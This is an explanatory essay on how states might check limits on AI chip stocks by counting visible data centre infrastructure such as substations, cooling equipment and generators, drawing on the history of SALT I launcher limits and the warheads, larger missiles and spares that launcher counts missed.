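# Limiting AI chips by counting visible data centre infrastructure, on the model of SALT I launcher limits

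## Why a limit on AI chips is hard to check

Researchers have proposed several international agreements to slow or halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Most of these proposals rely on controlling hardware, because building such a system takes thousands of specialised and expensive processors. If two rival states agree to a ceiling on the number of AI chips each may hold, each will want to check the other's total for itself.

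A limit on AI chips is hard to check partly because the chips are small. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes a standard cabinet of 72 AI chips that is a little over two metres tall and covers about half a square metre of floor. Such cabinets sit indoors, where satellites cannot photograph them. AI chips are also hard to define. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede that there is no clear boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips. Their draft therefore covers any sufficiently powerful group of chips that someone could configure for AI work.

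### What counts as one chip

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and others include Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

A country's or company's chip stock is all the AI chips it holds, whether running, idle or in storage. Chips that aren't running matter because they can be in use a month later. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, is meant to count chips that are ready for installation, some of which take a while to come online.

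A ceiling that counted each chip as one unit would constrain very little, because chips differ so much in speed. Speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a chip can perform per second. *Otus Supercomputer* (2025), a technical description of a research machine, lists an older Nvidia chip, the A100, at 312 trillion FLOP/s and its successor, the H100, at 989 trillion, both working with 16-bit numbers. Nvidia gives 4,000 trillion for its newest chip, Rubin, in the same format. Under a ceiling of 100,000 chips, a state that replaced 100,000 A100s with the same number of Rubins would stay within the limit while raising its capacity from the equivalent of about 32,000 H100s to about 400,000, an almost thirteenfold increase.

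Analysts deal with this by converting everything to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to the peak speed of one Nvidia H100:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

An A100 counts as about a third of an H100-equivalent, and Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

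The conversion can depend on which of a chip's peak speeds is used. A chip works faster on less precise numbers, and as a rough rule halving the number of bits doubles the speed. If every chip followed that rule, the ratio between two chips would be the same in any format. But Rubin's 8-bit speed is 17,500 trillion operations per second, more than four times its 16-bit speed. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the organisation estimates the capacity of data centres, uses the 8-bit figure. By that formula, one Rubin is 8.8 H100-equivalents, compared with 4.0 using 16-bit speeds.

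The draft treaty has the same problem. Scher and colleagues define the unit as either 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or a "Total Processing Performance" of 15,824, which is speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. The two definitions agree for an H100, since 989 × 16 = 15,824. For a Rubin working in 8-bit numbers, the second definition gives 17,500 × 8 = 140,000, which is again 8.8 units, compared with 4.0 under the first. Negotiators would have to specify the number format, and a state with many new chips would prefer 16-bit because it gives a lower count.

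Peak speed is also only a theoretical maximum. How much useful work a chip does depends partly on memory and communication between chips, which can improve faster than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, on an index that includes those factors, while capacity measured by 8-bit arithmetic speed alone grew 2.6-fold. A limit set in H100-equivalents would count only the smaller increase.

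Even the word "chip" needs a definition. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, so a cabinet with 36 superchips has 72 GPUs. In 2025 SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reported that Nvidia would begin counting the pieces of silicon inside each package instead of the packages. A 72-GPU cabinet would then have become a "144" with the same number of packages, but Nvidia now sells the Rubin cabinet under the number 72. If a treaty had relied on the maker's label, a marketing decision could have doubled its totals.

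The chips are also hard to find. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power, and the wide range shows how hard it is to count smuggled chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states might enforce AI agreements, starts from an Epoch AI count that traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, though not necessarily to their locations. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, but that would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

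### From the grid connection to the rack

Large numbers of AI chips need a building and a lot of electricity, and data centres provide both. It is easiest to trace the electricity from outside the building inward.

Data centres normally draw power from the grid through a substation, a fenced yard of transformers and cables close to the site. In China, a rectangular building often covers the substation. Some operators also generate their own power. The plan for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was to start on gas-fired generation and add a grid connection as the site grew. Operators also install backup generators, usually diesel, in rows alongside the buildings. The plans for one data centre in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic, include 238 backup generators.

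From there the power goes to the server hall, the building or room that houses the computers in racks, the cabinets described above. A rack in an ordinary data centre commonly uses about 10 kilowatts, whereas the processors in a 72-chip AI rack use more than 100, by Epoch AI's figures. Operators accept this density because the chips need to exchange data quickly, and short distances help.

The network fabric consists of the switches, cables and optical links that carry data between chips, letting many of them work on one task. Nvidia's NVLink connections join the 72 chips inside a Rubin rack. InfiniBand or Ethernet equipment joins the racks, which would otherwise operate as separate computers.

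Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, and air alone cannot remove it fast enough at these densities. Liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips, then leaves the rack and passes its heat to a separate loop of water, which carries it out of the hall to the cooling equipment. In one common design, a refrigeration unit called a chiller passes the heat to a cooling tower, where some water evaporates. In another, the chiller stands outdoors and large fans draw air across its coils. Both designs need equipment in the open air, usually on the roof or around the walls.

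An observer overhead can see the cooling equipment, the backup generators and the substation. Epoch AI searches satellite images for this combination, which distinguishes a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory. The roof hides the server racks and most of the network that connects the chips.

### IT power and peak PUE

Electrical power is the quantity that connects the visible equipment with the hidden computers. A site's IT power is the electrical power its computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. Its peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is its total power capacity divided by its IT power.

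If a site has a total capacity of 140 megawatts and a peak PUE of 1.4, its IT power is 140 ÷ 1.4 = 100 megawatts, and the other 40 go to cooling, lighting and electrical losses. A more efficient site with a peak PUE of 1.2 would have about 117 megawatts of IT power from the same total. Someone who knew a site's total capacity but not its PUE could therefore misjudge its IT power by about a sixth, even before considering the chips themselves.

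Both values are realistic. Epoch AI assumes that total capacity is 1.2 times IT power for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times for other operators unless it has better evidence. The 96 AI data centres in its database have 19.6 gigawatts of total capacity and 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, a ratio of 1.3.

Companies more often publish ordinary PUE, which is based on the energy a site used over a period, typically a year. It tends to be lower than peak PUE because cooling uses the most power on the hottest days. Google's average for 2025 was 1.09. Anyone who used that figure to calculate capacity would probably overestimate the IT power.

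IT power also includes the power used by ordinary processors, memory and network switches. Epoch AI estimates that in a data centre built around Nvidia's GB200, the AI chips account for only about 57 percent of IT power. Converting megawatts to a number of chips also requires an assumption about which chips are in the racks.

### The limits that proposals set

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four concentrate on verification methods and do not specify limits. The other four, all from 2025, give numerical limits: the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

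Their numbers measure two different things. FLOP is the total number of operations in a training run, the computation that produces a model. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast the hardware can work, and so how much of it there is.

| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Regulates training runs above | Bans processing speed above | Regulates processing speed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | no figure | 16 H100s |
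| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

"Regulates" means monitoring in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and licensing in the proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre. Scher and colleagues also set a separate, lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for banning further training of existing models.

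At the H100's 16-bit speed, a speed limit of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is equivalent to about 100 H100s, and one of 10²⁰ FLOP/s to about 100,000. The hardware thresholds therefore range from 16 chips to roughly 100,000. Even the top of that range is small by current standards, since Epoch AI puts the planned capacity of Stargate Abilene at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, twenty times Aguirre's cap.

How easily outsiders can check compliance depends on the size of the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find facilities down to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, as long as nobody is trying to hide them. A facility with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive cooling equipment outside. The 10¹⁹ cap in *A Narrow Path* is almost exactly at the smallest size satellites can reliably find, and all the thresholds for regulation are well below it.

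Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must sit in a declared facility open to inspection. They chose this threshold because it is low enough to make it hard to assemble a large training run from many small, unmonitored groups, but high enough that few private individuals would cross it by accident. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia sells a unit of four linked Rubin chips that slightly exceeds 16 H100-equivalents at 16-bit speed.

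### Chips held and training runs

A limit on training runs and a limit on chips restrict different things, though time connects them. The size of a run is roughly the speed of the hardware multiplied by how long it works. Sixteen H100s at full 16-bit speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴, the point at which the draft treaty bans a run. Ten thousand H100s would get there in 28 hours. A single Rubin rack would need about 40 days. (Real training falls short of peak speed, so actual times would be longer.)

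Limiting hardware therefore slows a forbidden training run, and a low enough limit makes the run impractical. Scher and colleagues use their 16-chip threshold to keep unmonitored hardware too slow for an illegal run, while inspectors monitor how larger groups of chips are used. None of the figures in the table caps a country's total chip stock. Such a cap would be blunter, since it would restrict harmless uses of chips along with dangerous ones.

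A limit on the number of chips held would also be easier to check than a limit on training runs. To enforce a limit on training runs, inspectors have to know what the chips are computing, and very little of that can be detected from outside the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the distinctive data traffic of a training run stays on the site's internal network. Verification would need inspectors or instruments inside the hall. To check a limit on chips held, states need only the total number. They might get it by tracking each chip from the factory onwards, which requires the cooperation of manufacturers and owners. Alternatively, they might look for something that large numbers of chips need and that a satellite can photograph.

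The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with ballistic missiles, because neither could count the missiles inside the other's silos and submarines. Their SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 limited the silos and launch tubes, which satellites could observe, and did not count the missiles and warheads inside. A limit on AI chips would likewise need a visible proxy to count in place of the chips, and it would have to come from the server halls, cooling equipment, electrical supply or network fabric. Could a count of any of these replace a count of the chips, and how large would the error be?

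## How SALT I counted launchers

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT I Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972, after two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. They signed it together with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles. The Interim Agreement was due to last five years while the two governments negotiated a more complete agreement. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) has eight short articles, a protocol and some agreed statements.

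### The freeze on land

Under Article I, the two states agreed not to start building additional fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. Most fixed ICBM launchers were silos, which are hardened underground shafts. The term "fixed" also covered soft pads, which are launch sites with little protection against attack, but it did not cover mobile launchers.

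The Soviet negotiators had wanted a narrower rule that froze only silos, according to *SALT -- Verification Panel Meeting, 9 February* (Odeen and Sonnenfeldt, 1972), a briefing memo for Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger. The Soviets later agreed to include launch pads but not mobile launchers, arguing that neither side had any mobile launchers to freeze. The Americans wanted to ban mobile launchers because they would be hard to verify, but settled for a unilateral statement that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

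Article I contains no number, so it is easier to check than a ceiling. An observer only has to notice a new launcher and doesn't need to know how many already exist. Gerard Smith, who later led the American delegation, similarly argued in July 1969 that if an agreement prohibited all further missiles, any change at all would alert the United States, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*.

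Each government still wanted to know the other's total. The commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) puts the United States at 1,054 operational ICBMs, with none under construction, and the Soviet Union at an estimated 1,618, including those under construction. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the same totals but describes them as silos, though the Soviet figure probably included soft pads. The American number had not changed since 1967. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the Soviet number rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks, at some 200 a year.

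At the start of that period, American analysts could count completed Soviet launchers almost exactly but were much less sure about those under construction. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *NSSM-28 Report* (1969), a study by several government agencies, projected that by the end of June 1969 the Soviet Union would have 904 to 914 hardened ICBM launchers and 142 soft ones, with another 228 to 290 under construction. The range is about 1 percent wide for completed hardened launchers and about 24 percent wide for launchers under construction.

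The agreement therefore needed a rule for unfinished launchers, and an agreed statement allowed each side to complete any fixed ICBM launcher under active construction on the date of signature. This made the starting date of the freeze important. Odeen and Sonnenfeldt recorded an American proposal of 31 July 1971 and a Soviet proposal of 31 July 1972, or the date the agreements took effect if later. The difference would not matter for ICBMs if the Soviet Union had started no new silos between those dates, as its negotiators hinted, but American officials were not certain of that. It mattered more for submarines, because the Soviet Union would start about nine in that period. The final dates were much closer to the Soviet proposal.

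### Replacing missiles inside the launchers

Article IV allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles and launchers. A state could replace an old missile in a silo with a better one, and the silo still counted as one launcher. The new missile could carry MIRVs, multiple warheads that can each strike a different target.

Article II barred both sides from converting launchers for light ICBMs, or for older types dating from before 1964, into launchers for modern heavy ones. The Americans worried most about the SS-9, the largest missile in the Soviet force. Without this article, the Soviet Union could have kept the same number of launchers and put SS-9s in many more of them.

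The two sides never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The Soviet negotiators promised not to convert light launchers into heavy ones but refused to define "heavy", so the American delegation issued its own definition on the day of signature. It would consider an ICBM heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the largest light ICBM then operational on either side. This definition did not bind the Soviet Union. Unilateral interpretations of the agreements had no weight, according to a declassified paper released by the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that ran American spy satellites.

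The delegations agreed that neither side would significantly enlarge its silos, a limit that a satellite could help to check. They also agreed not to significantly increase the number of test and training launchers, since a state could otherwise have built extra silos at a test range and called them experimental.

### Submarine tubes

Article III limited both submarine launch tubes and the modern submarines that carried them, and the Protocol gave the figures. The table also includes ICBM totals, which are not in the agreement's text.

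| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers at signature (not in the text) | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine tubes, base level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine tubes, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Tubes available only by giving up older launchers | 54 | 210 |
| Modern submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

A state could exceed its base level only by retiring an equal number of older launchers, either ICBM launchers of pre-1964 types or launch tubes on older submarines. The base levels covered nuclear-powered submarines, but the Protocol also counted modern missiles on any other type of submarine, to stop either side from putting new missiles on those instead.

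The limits on tubes and boats did not match exactly. The United States had 656 tubes on 41 submarines, or 16 per boat. Three more boats of that size would have brought it to its limit of 44 submarines but to only 704 tubes, six below the limit of 710. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) from Kissinger's office therefore describe the American option as about three boats and 48 missiles.

The limits constrained the Soviet Union more, because it was building eight or nine submarines a year. Notes from Kissinger's office calculate that without the limits, the Soviets could have had 80 to 85 modern boats with more than 1,000 missiles in five years. The same notes describe the Soviet submarine force, including boats under construction, as about equal to the American one. This is hard to reconcile with the base levels of 740 launch tubes for the Soviet Union and 656 for the United States. Either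 the description was imprecise or the 740 figure was partly the result of bargaining.

The agreement did not cover British and French missile submarines. The Soviet delegation declared that if America's NATO allies enlarged their fleets, the Soviet Union could add submarines to match. The Americans rejected the claim, and both sides repeated their positions on the day they signed.

### Why the negotiators chose launchers

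The United States preferred to count launchers even before the talks began. In January 1967, President Johnson proposed limiting "missile launchers". According to the NSSM-28 report, American officials then told Moscow that the limit would apply to launchers rather than missiles, to simplify verification, and that the United States would place "maximum reliance" on national means of checking it.

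The national means of verification were mostly satellites. CORONA, the first American photographic satellite, flew its first successful mission in August 1960. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, a history based on declassified files, explains that its pictures could show large objects such as buildings, submarines and aircraft, but few technical details. From 1963, a second satellite, GAMBIT, took much sharper pictures of a small number of targets, and was used to examine sites that CORONA had found. A freeze depends on being able to say that nothing new has been built. In 1968 American intelligence analysts reported that the Soviet Union had established no new ICBM complexes in the past year, and they were confident because they believed CORONA would have photographed any new complex.

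The satellites were much less useful for judging what a missile carried. At the July 1969 meeting, R. Jack Smith of the CIA said everyone agreed that the United States could not verify a ban on deploying MIRVs by its own means. Another declassified paper released by the National Reconnaissance Office gives the general rule that limits on the quality of weapons are usually harder to verify than limits on their quantity. Its example is launchers, whose number is easier to monitor than the type of warhead on top.

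Counting missiles would have required inspectors or some new method of checking. A later American proposal raised the same choice between limiting missiles and limiting launchers, and the Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that a state that reduced its missiles but kept its launchers could secretly put additional missiles into the existing silos and tubes. Removing the launchers prevents this, because a missile of this kind needs a launcher to be ready to fire.

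No inspectors were available to count launchers. According to a history of verification released by the National Reconnaissance Office, the United States insisted on some form of on-site inspection in every arms negotiation from 1946 to 1970, while the Soviet Union usually refused any inspection before complete disarmament. John McCloy, an adviser who had worked on the question for years, told the 1969 meeting that the Soviets regarded inspection as espionage.

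He also admitted that the United States had not really wanted inspectors either. When officials studied what inspections they would accept on American territory, they were reluctant in many respects, particularly the Atomic Energy Commission and members of Congress. Because the Soviets kept refusing inspections, the United States never had to decide, and it got some credit for having offered. At the meeting, Gerard Smith also asked how much classified information Americans would have to expose if inspectors examined weapons closely.

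By 1969 McCloy accepted that satellites had changed the old formulas for inspection, though he did not want to abandon the principle altogether. Some military officials still thought satellites were not enough. General Royal Allison, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, listed submarine construction among the things that would need on-site inspection. The SALT I agreement, which the United States signed in 1972, limited submarines without on-site inspection.

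In late 1970 an official at the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites, wrote that its representative needed to "temper the optimism" of the negotiating agencies about what its systems could do. The warning was about verification in general, including missile defences and mobile launchers, so it doesn't show that the silo count was wrong. The 1969 estimates for finished silos suggest the count was very good. But the warning does show how easily negotiators could extend their confidence from what satellites showed clearly to what they showed poorly.

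### Keeping the launchers visible

Relying on satellites created a new weakness, because either side could try to blind them or hide things from them. Article V dealt with this in three paragraphs.

The first provided that each state would use the "national technical means of verification at its disposal", consistently with international law. The phrase was a euphemism for satellites, radar and listening stations. Neither government discussed its spy satellites publicly, and the American one would not officially admit that it had any, so the agreement never specifies which means are allowed. In 1969, NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, had proposed an openly acknowledged satellite system built only for verification, but it was not adopted. It would have given the United States evidence it could show when accusing the other side of cheating.

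The vagueness worried some American officials. They had planned to state for the record that verification would not require any change in current practices, and the Soviet delegation had agreed not to respond. In February 1972 the delegation indicated that it would instead call the statement unnecessary. Major Harold Coyle, who followed the talks for the National Reconnaissance Office, noted a fear that without the statement the Soviet Union might later challenge the satellites or the American ground stations in other countries.

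The second paragraph banned interference with the other side's national technical means. Interference was a real danger, as the Soviet Union had tested anti-satellite weapons in October 1970. French newspapers then reported that someone had interfered with an American satellite. The National Reconnaissance Office had no sign of it, but the reports made NATO governments anxious for an explicit ban. The agreement did not define interference, and it was unclear whether developing anti-satellite weapons would count.

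The third paragraph of Article V banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification. A state could not, for instance, cover a silo field to stop the other side from counting. But neither side had to change its current practices for construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could go on doing so. Six days before signature, the American delegation made another unilateral statement, stressing the importance it attached to Article V, particularly for the fitting out and berthing of submarines. An AI agreement with the same exception would also let states continue their existing practices of enclosing infrastructure. China, for example, often houses substations inside buildings.

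Observation also had to be frequent enough. American planners in this period expected about four GAMBIT and four HEXAGON missions a year. HEXAGON, CORONA's successor, combined wide coverage with sharp pictures. In the most demanding case, monitoring an agreement would require six of each, costing an extra $144 million. The satellites sent their film back to Earth in capsules, so analysts might wait weeks for pictures of a particular site. This delay was tolerable for silos and submarines because both take a long time to build.

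The Nixon administration cancelled the HEXAGON satellite in spring 1969 to save money, then reversed the decision after the CIA pointed out in papers that the American proposals for the SALT talks all assumed it would exist.

### Where to take a suspicion

Photographs can suggest a violation without confirming it. At the 1969 meeting, Kissinger said officials had spent much time on what they could observe and less on the harder problem of how to respond to a suspected violation. R. Jack Smith favoured a joint commission where either side could ask about strange or disturbing evidence, but he expected more trouble if it became a court of inquiry.

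The ABM Treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could raise questions, and Article VI of the Interim Agreement gave it the same role for launchers. The commission was also supposed to work out procedures for dismantling old launchers and notifying the other side. None of this was ready in May 1972, so until the commission was set up, the governments would raise questions through their negotiating delegations or ordinary diplomatic channels.

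The Interim Agreement gave the commission no power to decide who was right. If talks failed, a state could tolerate the suspected violation or withdraw. To withdraw, it had to give six months' notice and state the "extraordinary events" that had jeopardised its supreme interests.

### Exchanging an old launcher for a new tube

The replacement rule was the most complicated part of the agreement to check, because it allowed new launchers as long as older ones were given up. For example, if the Soviet Union had 1,618 ICBM launchers and 740 submarine tubes and built one more submarine with 16 tubes, it would have to give up 16 older launchers, such as ICBM pads from before 1964.

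| Stage | ICBM launchers | Operational tubes | What satellites have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exchange | 1,618 | 740 | The 16 pads, and that they are an older type |
| The new submarine is in the water | 1,618 | 740 | An additional hull and its number of tubes |
| Sea trials begin | 1,618, with dismantling under way | 740 | The submarine leaving its berth, and work starting at the pads |
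| The exchange is complete | 1,602 | 756 | 16 pads that are no longer usable |

If the Soviet Union used its whole allowance to replace older ICBM launchers with submarine tubes, it would have 950 tubes and 1,408 ICBM launchers, and its total would stay at 2,358. American officials had reason to welcome such exchanges. Kissinger's office considered the older Soviet land-based missiles most useful for a first strike because they were large and poorly protected.

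The first stage is the easiest, because the pads don't move and GAMBIT can photograph them closely. The second is harder if the shipyard works under cover, because analysts may not see the hull until it emerges. They then need a picture clear enough to count the missile hatches on its deck.

The third stage depends on when the replacement submarine began its sea trials, because the agreed statement required dismantling to start then and to finish in the "shortest possible agreed period". An empty berth does not prove that trials have begun, since the submarine might only have moved to another dock. Even with six GAMBIT missions a year, about two months could pass between close photographs of a shipyard, so analysts could be wrong about the date by weeks. Notification helps because American analysts know where to point the camera once the Soviet Union has announced which pads it is dismantling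 and when.

At the last stage, the two sides need to agree on what a dismantled launcher looks like, because workers who only remove some equipment could bring it back. The agreement left this to the Standing Consultative Commission, so in May 1972 there was not yet a standard for what the final photograph had to show.

Nobody needs to count missiles at any point. The Soviet Union could store the 16 missiles from the old pads in a warehouse, and the agreement would not require it to destroy or even declare them.

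## What the launcher count missed

In September 1979 Raymond McCrory, who ran the CIA's support staff for SALT, told senators that the United States had no evidence that the Soviet Union had ever had more operational launchers than the Interim Agreement allowed (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Briefing on SALT I Compliance*, 1979). NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)* records that the agreement expired in October 1977, but that both governments had announced they would keep observing it while they negotiated its successor, SALT II. Between 1972 and 1979 the two countries added thousands of warheads.

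### More warheads in the same launchers

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers, 1972 | 1,710 | about 2,350 |
| Missile launchers, 1979 | 1,710 | about 2,350 |
| Strategic warheads, 1972 | about 5,700 | about 2,500 |
| Strategic warheads, about 1979 | over 10,000 | about 5,000 |

The 1972 launcher totals come from the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties*, and the 1979 totals come from data the two governments exchanged when they signed SALT II. The 1972 warhead figures are estimates by American defence officials. The later warhead figures come from Friel (2012) and cover the period shortly before SALT II. By these figures, the American warhead total rose by at least three quarters and the Soviet total doubled. Both totals include weapons carried by bombers, which SALT I did not limit, but MIRVs account for most of the growth.

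The American Minuteman III missile carried three warheads and went into silos that had held single-warhead missiles. Putting it in 550 silos added 1,100 warheads and no launchers. The effect was larger at sea, because the Poseidon missile usually carried about ten warheads. A submarine with 16 tubes could then aim at about 160 targets instead of 16. A closed silo or missile hatch looks the same in a photograph however many warheads the missile inside carries.

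The United States had reason to leave MIRVs out of the agreement both because they were difficult to check and because it had little wish to give up its lead in the technology. The talks were due to begin in September 1968, but the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia and then a change of president delayed them by more than a year. In that time the United States successfully tested MIRVs, about five years ahead of the Soviet Union according to *SALT Treaties*.

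American officials also expected the Soviet Union to catch up slowly. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979), a critical paper from a conservative research institute, collects their predictions from 1972. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, thought the limit on force size would probably slow Soviet progress. General Allison, by then a member of the SALT delegation, guessed the Soviet Union would not put MIRVs on all its SS-9s. Two years later it began deploying the first of four new ICBMs, three of which carried MIRVs. Podvig (2008) explains in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* that adding warheads to ICBMs was the centre of the Soviet modernisation programme, and that even SALT II limited it only moderately. Between 1972 and 1990, the two countries added more than 13,000 strategic warheads.

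The Heritage Foundation argued that SALT I had legitimised the Soviet MIRV build-up. This is hard to establish, because without the agreement the Soviet Union could have installed the same MIRVs and also dug more silos for them. But the predictions were clearly wrong, and the launcher count did not show this in advance.

### A larger missile in the same silo

The agreed limit on enlarging silos let a silo's dimensions grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent, but the two governments did not settle which dimensions. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume is proportional to its depth times the square of its diameter. Making it 15 percent deeper adds 15 percent to the volume. Making it 15 percent wider adds 32 percent (1.15² = 1.32), and doing both adds 52 percent (1.15³ = 1.52).

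Paul Nitze, one of the negotiators, told Congress that the limit allowed an increase of 15 percent in only one dimension, or possibly some combination of two. But Kissinger told the National Security Council (1975) that March that the two sides had never fully defined the limit. He also said that Brezhnev had first agreed in Moscow to no increase at all, but that a Soviet official withdrew the offer the next day.

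The SS-19 tested the limit when it replaced the SS-11 in many Soviet silos. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) puts the volume of the SS-11 at 69 cubic metres and that of the SS-19 at about 100, an increase of 45 percent. The foundation's 1979 paper puts the increase at more than 60 percent. Either increase is far larger than the volume a silo gains from being made 15 percent deeper.

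The SS-19 fitted because a silo is much bigger than the missile inside it. Carl Duckett of the CIA told the National Security Council that the Soviets had deepened some silos by 15 percent, and Kissinger explained that the new missile also made better use of the existing space. If a silo held 200 cubic metres, for instance, an SS-11 would fill about 35 percent of it. If the silo were made 15 percent deeper, an SS-19 would fill about 43 percent.

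Some of the empty space lets hot exhaust escape when the missile's engine fires inside the silo. Cold launch reduces the need for this space by pushing the missile out with compressed gas before the engine ignites. The defence analyst Colin Gray, quoted by the Heritage Foundation, estimated that this could increase a silo's usable diameter by up to half. The SS-19 used the ordinary hot method, but two other new Soviet missiles, the SS-17 and SS-18, used cold launch. Gray concluded that the silo limit did not meaningfully restrain the size of "light" missiles.

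The SS-19 was far over the size in the American definition of a heavy missile, but the Soviet Union had never accepted that definition. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary in 1972, had also told a senator that Soviet light missiles could grow by only about 30 percent in volume, but that did not bind Moscow either. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary in 1975, told the National Security Council that the Soviets had violated the American unilateral statement but not the treaty. Such statements "make you feel good, but not much else", he said. Kissinger pointed out that the United States could do the same with its planned MX missile, and do it better, because American silos had more unused space.

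Sidney Graybeal, the first American commissioner on the Standing Consultative Commission, later gave senators a similar account. The limit on silo dimensions kept the SS-9 out of SS-11 silos, as the Americans had intended, but he said nobody should have dreamed that it would also solve the problem of the SS-19.

The Soviet Union began testing the SS-19 in April 1973, but analysts could not work out its volume precisely until later, and the United States did not raise the matter until early 1975. The two sides then moved the question to the SALT II talks. SALT II separated light from heavy missiles by their launch weight and their throw-weight, roughly the payload a missile can carry. The SS-19 became the largest missile that still counted as light.

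William Clements, the deputy defence secretary, had another objection to volume as a measure. He told the National Security Council that technology was moving towards miniaturisation, with more and more capability in a small space. A limit on volume would therefore restrict capability less each year, even if everyone kept to it.

### Spare missiles and mobile launchers

The agreement set no limit on missiles in storage. Spares are of little use if a launch wrecks the silo, but cold launch does much less damage than hot launch. In December 1978 a panel of the House Armed Services Committee reported that the SS-17 and SS-18 already let the Soviet Union reload its silos. *Alarming Soviet Developments*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes the panel, which had heard testimony that reloading would take only hours.

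American intelligence could tell that Soviet launchers could be reloaded and estimate how long it would take. It could not count spare missiles the way it counted launchers, because they were hidden in factories and warehouses. The Soviet Union had also released no hard data about its weapons, so the published totals were American estimates, as the Heritage Foundation complained. According to Kissinger, the agreement froze the number of Soviet heavy missile launchers at 308. One spare missile for each would have doubled the number of heavy missiles without changing the launcher count.

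SALT II tried to address rapid reloading but never defined "rapid". American officials informally took it to mean anything under 24 hours. On that reading, compliance could depend on whether a state needed 23 hours or 25, which a satellite could hardly have detected unless it happened to photograph an exercise.

Mobile launchers were a different problem because they can move between satellite passes, so two photographs of a truck in different places may show one launcher or two. The United States had only its own unilateral statement opposing their deployment.

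The Soviet Union later developed two related mobile missiles, the intercontinental SS-16 and the SS-20, which used the SS-16's first two stages. SALT did not cover the SS-20 because its range was shorter, but adding a third stage or reducing the payload could have made it intercontinental. According to a 1977 article by Laird that the Heritage Foundation cites, American analysts decoded radio signals from a test and believed that an SS-20 had carried about 2,000 pounds of ballast, which the Soviets could have replaced with fuel.

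In 1979 the State Department judged that the Soviet Union had not deployed any mobile ICBMs. It also said that an SS-20 could reach Alaska from its likely bases but not the contiguous United States, and that it was confident of detecting the long-range tests a modified version would need. That confidence is plausible, since a long-range test is much harder to hide than a truck. But that September *Aviation Week* reported that some intelligence analysts believed 40 SS-16 mobile ICBMs were already in place, and censors removed the CIA's reply from the published hearing.

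Graybeal thought the unilateral statement might have discouraged the Soviets from deploying the SS-16, or might have had no effect. SALT II replaced the statement with a ban on the missile.

### Disputes over what the satellites saw

In February 1978 the State Department sent the Senate a report on every compliance question either government had raised. The Heritage Foundation's 1978 paper quotes much of it and disputes many of its conclusions. The Senate committee printed an updated version from July 1979.

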